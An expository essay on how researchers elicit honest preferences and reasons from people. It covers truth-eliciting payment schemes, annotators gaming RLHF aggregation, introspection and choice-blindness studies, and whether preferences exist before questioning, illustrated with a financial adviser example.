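Payment can encourage honesty by making false answers costly. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if people do best by reporting truthfully. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a famous procedure of this kind for finding the most that someone would pay for something.

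Suppose a client would pay up to £60 for an hour with an independent adviser. The researcher asks the client for this maximum, and a computer then draws a random price between £0 and £100. The client buys the hour at the drawn price unless that price is higher than the figure the client gave, in which case there is no sale.

An honest client buys 60% of the time and gains £30 on average from each purchase, for an expected gain of £18. A client who says £80 also buys at prices between £60 and £80. This happens 20% of the time and loses £10 on average, which reduces the expected gain to £16. A client who says £40 misses good purchases at prices between £40 and £60, and also has an expected gain of £16. Understating doesn't win a discount because the client's figure only determines whether they buy, while the computer sets the price.

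However, small lies cost little. Misstating the figure by d pounds costs d²/200 pounds on average, which is £2 for a lie of £20 but only 12.5p for a lie of £5.

The procedure works because the researcher acts on the client's answer. Rewarding an honest forecast is similarly easy. If a client says that fund A has a 70% chance of beating fund B this year, the researcher can wait until December and pay according to the result. But no later event will settle whether an adviser recommended fund A for the client's sake. A researcher who had a reliable record of the motive wouldn't need to ask. And if the researcher paid more for the answer "I did it for the commission", advisers would give that answer whether it was true or not.

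The researcher can pay for an answer to a related question. For example, the firm could use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to ask how much salary each adviser would give up to have equal commissions on all funds. Advisers would have a financial reason to answer honestly, but their answers would show how much they would pay for a future arrangement, not why they sold fund A last March.

### Bayesian truth serum

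In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to pay for honest answers that nobody can check. It is called the *Bayesian truth serum*, and it asks each respondent for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k receives the score

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The term before the plus sign is the *information score*, which is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the *prediction score*, which reaches its maximum of zero when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

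The information score favours honesty because people treat their own case as evidence about others. Suppose all the advisers in a large firm start out thinking it equally likely that 50% or 10% of them let the commission influence them. An adviser who was influenced takes this as a sign that influence is common, so by Bayes' rule they give the 50% case a probability of 5/6 and predict that 43% will say "yes". An adviser who was not influenced predicts 24%.

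If the true share is 50% and everyone answers honestly, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 32%. "Yes" is therefore more common than predicted and earns 0.43 (using natural logarithms), while "no" earns −0.27. If the true share is 10%, "yes" earns −0.95 and "no" earns 0.20. Advisers don't know which case they are in, so they weigh the two by how likely they think each is. An influenced adviser expects 0.20 from saying "yes" and −0.19 from saying "no", while an uninfluenced adviser expects −0.45 from "yes" and 0.03 from "no", so each expects to earn more by telling the truth.

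This result depends on several assumptions. There must be many respondents, and they must start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same experience. They must also expect the others to be honest. If all the advisers expect one another to deny being influenced, they will predict almost no "yes" answers, and a single "yes" will not be surprisingly common. Finally, respondents must care more about the score than about whatever made them want to lie, and a small reward is unlikely to persuade a firm that fears a tax investigation. When the Ugandan researchers tried the method on 1,320 firms, 10% admitted evading tax, compared with 9% under direct questioning.

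Even if every assumption holds, the method only rewards people for saying what they believe. An adviser who was swayed by the commission but sincerely believes otherwise will make the same predictions as someone who really was uninfluenced, and will expect the highest score from saying "no". The payment therefore can't correct the adviser's mistake.

### Misreporting when honesty pays

An incentive-compatible scheme guarantees that answering honestly is people's best strategy, but they may not realize it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people answer honestly under such a scheme, using a question with an obvious honest answer. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red rather than blue, say 80%, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red.

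A student who reported probability q that the urn was red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Economists call this the *binarized scoring rule*. If the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% gives 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Honest reporting gives the best chance of winning, but reporting 70% instead lowers that chance by only about one percentage point.

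All the students heard that they would maximise their chance of winning by giving their most accurate guess. One group of 60 also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report, while another group of 60 did not. In the group that saw the numbers, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in the other group. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Seeing the numbers mainly increased false reports that were too close to 50%. Some students explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

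A third group had a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning for any report, and still gave false reports 32.5% of the time. When Danz and colleagues let 162 people choose directly between the pairs of chances, with no question about beliefs, most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance. Many people seem to dislike having a small chance of winning in either case, and will accept a slightly lower overall chance to avoid it.

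Both groups of 60 faced the same payment rule, so the damage came from seeing the rule in detail. This does not show that payment is useless, and Danz and colleagues note that earlier experiments favoured incentive-compatible payment over no payment. A researcher could hide the details, but participants would then be relying on an assurance that honesty pays, and the size of the incentives could hardly be what persuaded them. Danz and colleagues find this unsatisfactory and suggest asking for less precision in exchange for a simpler reward, such as a fixed prize if the outcome a person called most likely happens.

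The distortion can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Without the numbers, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than women's after allowing for performance. Adding the numbers reduced the gap to 4 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

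People might take more care over an important decision than over a small laboratory prize. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel in 2014 and 2015. A central system matched applicants to places using *deferred acceptance*, which considers each applicant for their first choice and moves down their list only when a programme rejects them. Nobody can lose a lower choice by aiming too high, so applicants do best by ranking places in their true order of preference.

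Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants could rank the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and the largest were worth about $23,000 a year. Programmes never saw the applicants' lists, and every email from the matching system told applicants to submit their true preferences. Even so, of the 652 lists that included both versions of a place, 73 (11.2%) ranked the unfunded version above the funded one. When Hassidim and colleagues also count lists that included the unfunded version but left out the funded one, they find that applicants misrepresented their preferences in 137 of 704 lists (19.5%).

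When asked why they had misreported, applicants mostly said that they had thought their chances were slim or had hoped to improve their odds of admission. Applicants whom no programme considered acceptable were about twice as likely to misreport as the others. Most of the mistakes made no difference, because the applicant would not have won a scholarship anyway. Hassidim and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 10 of the 130 applicants who misreported lost a scholarship as a result. So many of these people had little incentive to be honest, even though the decision was important.

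A few applicants may have had a reason that the theory leaves out, such as ranking the scholarship lower because they wanted to avoid the disappointment of a rejection. Such reasons are less likely to apply to cash prizes. Hassidim and colleagues also analysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which 72 students ranked four sums of money, this time without being told that honesty was the best strategy. About 29% of the lists did not rank the sums from largest to smallest. Students randomly placed near the back of the queue made this mistake far more often than those near the front.

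A developer who trained a model on the Israeli lists would have good reason to treat them as honest, because the stakes were high and lying could not help the applicants. The model would still wrongly learn that some people prefer a place without a scholarship. Asking the applicants afterwards would not have fixed all of these errors, because only 29 of the 53 misreporting applicants who answered a follow-up survey admitted to misreporting.

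### Annotators who want to steer a model

Annotators have a different reason to misreport if they care how the finished model behaves. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana wants 4, Ben wants 8, and the developer uses the mean. If both are honest, the setting is 6. If Ana reports 0 instead, the setting drops to 4, which is what she wants. Ben can respond by reporting 10, which raises it to 5. The dataset then contains 0 and 10 instead of their real preferences, 4 and 8.

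If Cleo, who wants 6, joins them and the developer uses the median, honest reports of 4, 6 and 8 produce a setting of 6. If Ana reports 0 instead, the median is still 6. She can change it only by reporting more than 6, which makes the result worse for her. Similarly, Ben can change it only by reporting less than 6, which makes the result worse for him. Cleo already has the setting she wants.

Training a chatbot is harder than choosing a single number because replies have many features and the developer has to infer annotators' preferences from how they compare replies. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a simplified version of this problem. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that an annotator can answer comparisons as if their weights were different. A training method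 is *strategyproof* if no annotator can do better by lying, whatever the others do.

They prove that two existing methods are not strategyproof. We can apply their example for one of these methods to Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana cares only about frankness and Ben only about caution. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, while Reply B scores 0.75 on frankness and 0 on caution. The method adds up the annotators' rewards, so if both are honest it picks A, with a total of 1 against 0.75. Now suppose Ana pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes frankness. Reply A then appears worthless to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B. Ana's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

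In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They do this by claiming to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to come with the reply they slightly prefer.

Removing every incentive to lie can also make the trained model much worse for the annotators as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. They treat the training problem as an election and apply a classic theorem about voting. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can choose among three or more options and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must always get their way. A training method that always obeys one annotator will do badly whenever the others all want something else. This is a worst case, and the loss would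 be small if the annotators mostly agreed.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate protection. Their algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has three steps:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of weights that could plausibly have produced the same answers. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable.)
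2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across annotators. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

An annotator can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per annotator would halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the ways the model could behave.

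The added assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently, for example by becoming franker without becoming less cautious. In the example above, the model can become franker only by giving up all caution. Real replies often involve similar trade-offs, and developers don't have a complete list of the features people care about.

The median also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose two annotators mildly like safety warnings, with a weight of +1 each, and a third finds them unbearable, with a weight of −10. The mean is about −2.7, so a developer who used it would leave warnings out, but the algorithm uses the median, which is +1, and would include them. It has to ignore the size of the −10 because it can't distinguish real hatred of warnings from exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the loss from using the median shrinks as more annotators join,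 but this requires the median to approach the mean. That happens if people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else.

Annotators would also have to believe that exaggerating is pointless, and the Israeli applicants show that some people will not believe this however often they hear it. Using the median would at least limit the harm to the model. If Ana reported 0 out of habit, the chatbot would still have a caution setting of 6. But the dataset would record 0 as her preference, which would mislead another developer who reused it to learn what she wants.

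## How accurately can people report why they choose?

Privacy and payment can help people report why they acted only if they know why. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how often people know this. In some experiments, people confidently give reasons that can't be true, while in others they describe their choices accurately.

### Reasons that people work out afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known case for doubting people's reports, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, they work out what would plausibly make a person do it and give that as the reason. They may well be right, but an outsider could have made the same guess.

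In a study presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that a pair's place on a table, unlike its knit or weave, doesn't seem a plausible reason to like it.

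In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such tests, seeing the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

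A third study, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested whether people know anything about their reasons that an outsider doesn't. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such details would affect their own judgment. The researchers could calculate each detail's actual effect by comparing the ratings of participants who had seen it with the ratings of those who hadn't.

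| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people.

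### Objections to the stockings study

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a participant could be right to say that something else mattered more. For example, if 20% of students in the detergent study gave the expected word after seeing the pair, and 10% would have given it anyway, then about half of those who gave it didn't need the pair. "My mother uses Tide" may be the correct explanation for them. The study shows that the group as a whole overlooked a cause, but not which students were wrong.

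Another limitation of the stockings study is that the pairs were identical, so no shopper could have had a good reason to prefer one. People may understand their choices better when the options differ. Critics who reanalysed the job application study's data with different statistical tests concluded that participants did have some access to their own thinking.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings study, argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is for. Shoppers might accurately observe themselves comparing one pair with the next. The position of the stockings is a cause of that process but not part of it, so failing to notice its effect is not a failure of introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what caused an adviser to recommend fund A.

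Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, and may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. So the adviser may correctly report having tried to find the best fund for the client, without knowing that the commission made fund A look better. A dataset could then correctly record "serve the client" as the adviser's goal, but it would be wrong to record this as the full explanation of the recommendation.

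### Explaining a choice that one didn't make

To show that a particular person's reason is false, a researcher needs to know something about the choice that the person doesn't. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to create this situation in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the decision. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

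Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces looked very different, they noticed no more than 27%. The overall rate rises to at most 26% if it includes swaps that participants mentioned only in an interview afterwards. Johansson and colleagues named this effect *choice blindness*.

Some of the explanations had to be false, because they referred to features that only the wrong photograph had. For example, dark hair couldn't have been the reason for picking a blonde woman. Other explanations fitted the original choice. One participant, while looking at a solemn face, said they had chosen the woman because she smiled. Many explanations were too general to match to either photograph.

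Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that people also invent reasons for choices they really made. The ratings alone don't show this, because a true explanation can sound as confident as a false one.

People can also miss swaps between things they taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), participants chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their favourite again and explained the choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes the effect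 as persisting when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure, so boredom or politeness may not fully explain the missed switches.

### Swapped replies in an annotation task

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted this method to the kind of data developers use for RLHF. Fifty people on Prolific each chose the better reply in 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. After half of these choices, Wu showed them a single reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per participant, this was the reply they had rejected.

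Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's measure, 91% went undetected. Language models sorted the justifications into four kinds, with some manual checking.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that this was the wrong reply | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praised details about Columbus that were only in the original choice |
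| Described the reply they had rejected | 42 | 21% | Praised a list of steps that was only in the swapped reply |
| Too vague to match to either reply | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the "morning star". The participant chose a reply that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate and repeated its claim about how bright Lucifer is.

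Only 21% of the justifications clearly described the wrong reply, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often people invented reasons. A larger share described the right reply, even though it was no longer on the screen. Some of these participants may have noticed the swap and carried on, since someone paid to finish a task has little reason to stop and report what looks like a fault in the website. Forty per cent of all participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had not objected to any swap.

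Wu argues that this distinction makes no difference to developers, because an annotator who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same bad data as one who doesn't notice. That is true if a platform mixes up people's answers. But the distinction matters when judging whether people know their own reasons, because participants who said nothing may have known theirs.

The swap happened after participants had chosen, so their failure to object is no evidence that the original choice was wrong. The participant in the Lucifer example may have had a good reason for preferring the reply about Venus, then lost track of which reply they had picked. In that case, their justification would be misleading, but their original label would still correctly record their preference. The experiment therefore casts doubt on people's stated reasons and on their memory of what they chose.

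To test the labels, a researcher could show people the same pairs again and see whether they made the same choices, which Wu lists as future work. Participants did agree with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This suggests that many of the comparisons were close, but it measures disagreement between different people, and not whether one person would give the same answer twice. (Wu argues more broadly that people form such preferences during the task, and ran separate experiments on AI judges and reward models.)

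The result may not apply directly to commercial annotation. Standard RLHF data consist of choices without written reasons, and many professional platforms keep both replies on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The result is most relevant to developers who collect explanations as well as choices. If the sales file listed fund B as the adviser's recommendation because of a clerical error, the adviser might give a researcher a sensible defence of it.

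### Checking people's accounts against a hundred choices

Choice blindness experiments test whether people notice a false record of a single choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can describe the pattern in many choices, and found that they often can. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table showed how each option scored on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The homes were hypothetical, but participants who chose films had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

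Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. To check these ratings, Morris and colleagues estimated what had mattered from the choices themselves. In the standard model, a person gives each home the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x is the home's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. The person tends to choose the home with the higher value. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen has a value of 0.75. One that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen has a value of 0.575, so this person would usually pick the first. Someone who cared mainly about kitchens would pick the second. With 100 such choices, a computer can find the weights that best explain what the person did.

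Many people choose in a simpler way, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of three shortcuts. A person might decide on a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or consider which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Sixty percent of participants used at least one of these shortcuts. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did the full calculation, so they may have misjudged people's self-knowledge.

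The main measure of accuracy was the correlation, across the nine attributes, between the weights a participant reported and the weights that best fitted their choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights followed exactly the same pattern, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
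| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified all their shortcuts correctly (17% by guessing) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are high. When Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. People were much worse at reporting their shortcuts, and most got at least one wrong. They apparently knew more about what they cared about than about how they had used it to decide.

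Accurate reports could still come from the kind of guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson described. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed new participants all of one earlier participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and shortcuts. If people learn about themselves only by applying common beliefs and watching what they do, these observers should have been as accurate as the earlier participants were about themselves.

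The observers did worse, even though the people who had made the choices received no bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (about 0.32). People also identified their own shortcuts better than observers did, though by a smaller margin. Nisbett and Wilson themselves had proposed this comparison as a test of self-awareness, and people passed it here.

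The participants may have had advantages over the observers besides introspection. For example, someone who has always hated small flats could report this from memory. Morris and colleagues doubt that such advantages explain the gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers demographically similar to the original participant also did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled the explanation out, but a developer may not need to, because an accurate report is useful whether it comes from introspection or memory.

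A bigger question is how far the results apply outside the experiment. Participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, had at least seven seconds for each choice, and reported their weights soon afterwards. Every attribute was labelled on the screen, and few people would be embarrassed to admit caring about traffic. The researchers also randomised the order of the two homes and didn't ask about it, so the studies didn't test whether people would notice the kind of influence found in the stockings study.

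Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues found nothing that reliably predicted it. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a developer can't identify accurate reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

*People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people may invent reasons mainly when they had little to base the decision on, which could reconcile these results with choice blindness. That would fit a choice between two mediocre chatbot replies. It fits less well with the jam experiment, or with Johansson and colleagues' finding that people were no better at spotting swaps between faces that looked less alike. The two kinds of experiment also measure different abilities, since someone could forget which home they picked in the 37th choice and still know that they kept picking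 the larger one.

### Motives in questionnaires and stories

Developers may also want to know about broader motives, such as whether a person is driven by achievement or by power. The simplest method is a questionnaire, but some psychologists believe that people cannot observe these motives in themselves, and use the Picture Story Exercise instead. Participants write stories about pictures of social situations, and trained coders score the stories for themes such as mastering a challenge or having an impact on others.

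The two methods barely agree. In *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) combined 167 correlations from studies of 6,151 people. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated an overall correlation of 0.13, so one measure accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation (the wish for close relationships) and 0.04 for power. The correlation for power could easily be zero. Even 0.13 may be too high. Older studies tended to report larger correlations, possibly because researchers then published mainly the studies in which the measures agreed.

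Köllner and Schultheiss argue that the two methods measure different motives, so disagreement between them need not mean that either is inaccurate. In their view, story scores reflect what a person finds emotionally rewarding, while questionnaires reflect the person's values, beliefs and goals, and the two belong to separate systems that predict different outcomes. Someone could sincerely value achievement and pursue it for years but get little pleasure from it. Their questionnaire answers would be accurate even if their stories contained hardly any themes of achievement.

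Other psychologists have blamed the methods. Questionnaires usually ask about people's behaviour in general, while people write the stories in response to particular pictures. When researchers wrote questions to match the story themes, one study found better agreement, but others failed to repeat the result. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* notes that unreliable measurements can also make related motives look unrelated.

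The standard correction for unreliability divides the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Köllner and Schultheiss's average reliabilities were 0.86 for stories and 0.75 for questionnaires. Dividing their uncorrected correlation of 0.095 by √(0.86 × 0.75) gives about 0.12, close to the 0.13 they obtained by correcting each result separately. However, the reliability for stories is based on agreement between coders, who can agree perfectly on a story even if its author would write a very different one next week. If the true reliability of the stories were only 0.30, the corrected correlation would still be weak, at about 0.20, so unreliability alone probably can't explain the disagreement between the two measures.

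These results don't show that people are wrong about their goals, which are closer to what the questionnaires measure than to what the stories measure. In the studies that asked about goals rather than general motives, the correlation with story scores was no higher, at 0.09. The practical risk is treating one measure as a substitute for the other. If an adviser says they want to help people, a developer shouldn't assume that the adviser will enjoy helping or keep doing it when nobody is watching.

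### Which accounts deserve more trust?

People's accounts are most believable when they have made many similar choices between options with clear, familiar differences. An adviser who has compared hundreds of funds on fees, risk and past returns can probably say which of these mattered most. Professional training may also help. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists described how they weighed information. In almost all of these studies, the descriptions at least partly matched their actual judgements. Nisbett and Wilson explained this by suggesting that the professionals remembered the rules they had learned. If so, an adviser who departs from the rules without noticing may still recite them when asked for a reason.

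People's explanations of a single choice between similar options deserve less trust, especially if the order, the layout or their mood could have affected the choice. People rarely think of such influences as reasons. But asking about an influence directly can lead them to report an effect it didn't have. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a power saw made a noise outside while students watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when the experimenter asked about it, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

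Researchers should ask people for their reasons soon after they choose, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people forget the details of a decision over time and fill the gaps with stock explanations, but the experiments described here did not compare short delays with long ones. Asking quickly also doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Wu's participants saw the justification page less than a second after choosing, and many still described the wrong reply or wrote something too vague to use.

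Concrete questions are also safer than a general "why?". An adviser asked "What were you trying to find for this client?" has to report an intention, which people are relatively well placed to know. The answer to "How much did fees matter compared with past returns?" is the kind of report that Morris and colleagues found to be accurate. "Did the commission affect you?" is just as concrete, but a sincere "no" is much weaker evidence, because the adviser may never have noticed the influence and has good reason not to look for it.

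## Does a goal exist before someone asks about it?

An adviser can pursue a goal without noticing it. If they switch to whichever fund pays them more every time the commissions change, a researcher may reasonably infer that they want the money, even if they sincerely deny it. Another adviser may have picked fund A because it came first on the screen. When asked what they wanted for the client, they say "steady growth", but they would have said "low risk" if the question had mentioned risk. They had no such goal when they made the sale, so they aren't hiding one or failing to notice one, and privacy, payment or self-knowledge can't make their answer correct.

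### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers use the term *non-attitude* for an answer given by someone who has no view on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case that such answers are common, using a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had picked a side at random.

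Converse doubted that people were simply changing their minds, because their answers did not drift further from their original ones over time. If everyone had a 35% chance of switching sides every two years, 65% would be on their original side after two years, but only 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, after four. In the survey, answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 just as well as answers from 1958 did. A mixture of two groups would produce this pattern. If 30% of people hold a fixed view and 70% answer at random, then 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 65% will take the same side in any two interviews, however far apart.

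This model almost perfectly fitted people's answers to a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted answers to other questions less well, and people's party loyalties were much more stable than their views on policy.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which examined the same survey, rejects Converse's conclusion, partly because people's answers can vary even when they have an attitude. The disagreement is hard to settle because the answers can look much the same whether most people have no opinion or everyone has a weak one. Suppose everyone leans slightly to one side and gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time. The share giving the same answer twice is then 0.77² + 0.23², again about 65%, however long the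 gap between interviews. Both accounts also predict that a little under half will give the same answer all three times.

Converse partly answered this objection by pointing out that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers about it, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation. But the others may still have had weak opinions rather than answering at random. A developer could detect a weak opinion by asking the same person often enough, but would learn nothing from any number of random answers.

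### Preferring both bets

People can also form a preference during the question, from whatever the question brings to mind. Such a *constructed preference* differs from a coin flip because it depends on the question in a predictable way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets. They offered one student these two, for points that they would later convert into money:

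- Bet A: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.
- Bet B: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.

On average, A is worth 385 points and B is worth 386. When the student had to choose which bet to play, he picked B all three times. When he had to name the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he asked for 550 points for A and 400 for B. So he preferred B when choosing and A when pricing. The researchers ran the sale using the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which gave him good reason to state his prices honestly.

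Lichtenstein then showed him how this pattern could lose him points. He agreed that he would buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, and sell B for 401. That would leave him with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could then repeat the trades. The student saw the problem but struggled to fix it. He could cut his price for A to 399, but only to look rational, because he wouldn't really sell the bet for so little. He also wouldn't be happier playing A instead.

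Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, here 1,600 points, and don't adjust it downwards enough. People who choose between two bets can compare them directly, so the near-certain win stands out.

In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic with imaginary bets, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Across all pairs and students, this predicted reversal occurred 42.5% of the time and the opposite reversal only 3.1%. The researchers tried to explain the results with a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, but the model could not fit the results at any error rates. When they used real payments and gave people three chances to consider each answer, 11 of 14 students still made the predicted reversal at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced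 Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same finding in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

The student had a goal before anyone questioned him, which was to win points, but he had no settled ranking of two ways to pursue it. Similarly, an adviser may have always wanted to do well by clients without ever weighing higher returns against lower risk. One researcher might ask the adviser to choose between two funds, and another might ask how much each fund is worth to the client. The researchers could record opposite priorities, and each could get the same result again by repeating their own question.

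### Four kinds of annotation

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort the answers into four categories, illustrated here by cases in which one PRISM participant gave the same reply different scores.

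| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
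| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They looked for similar items that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

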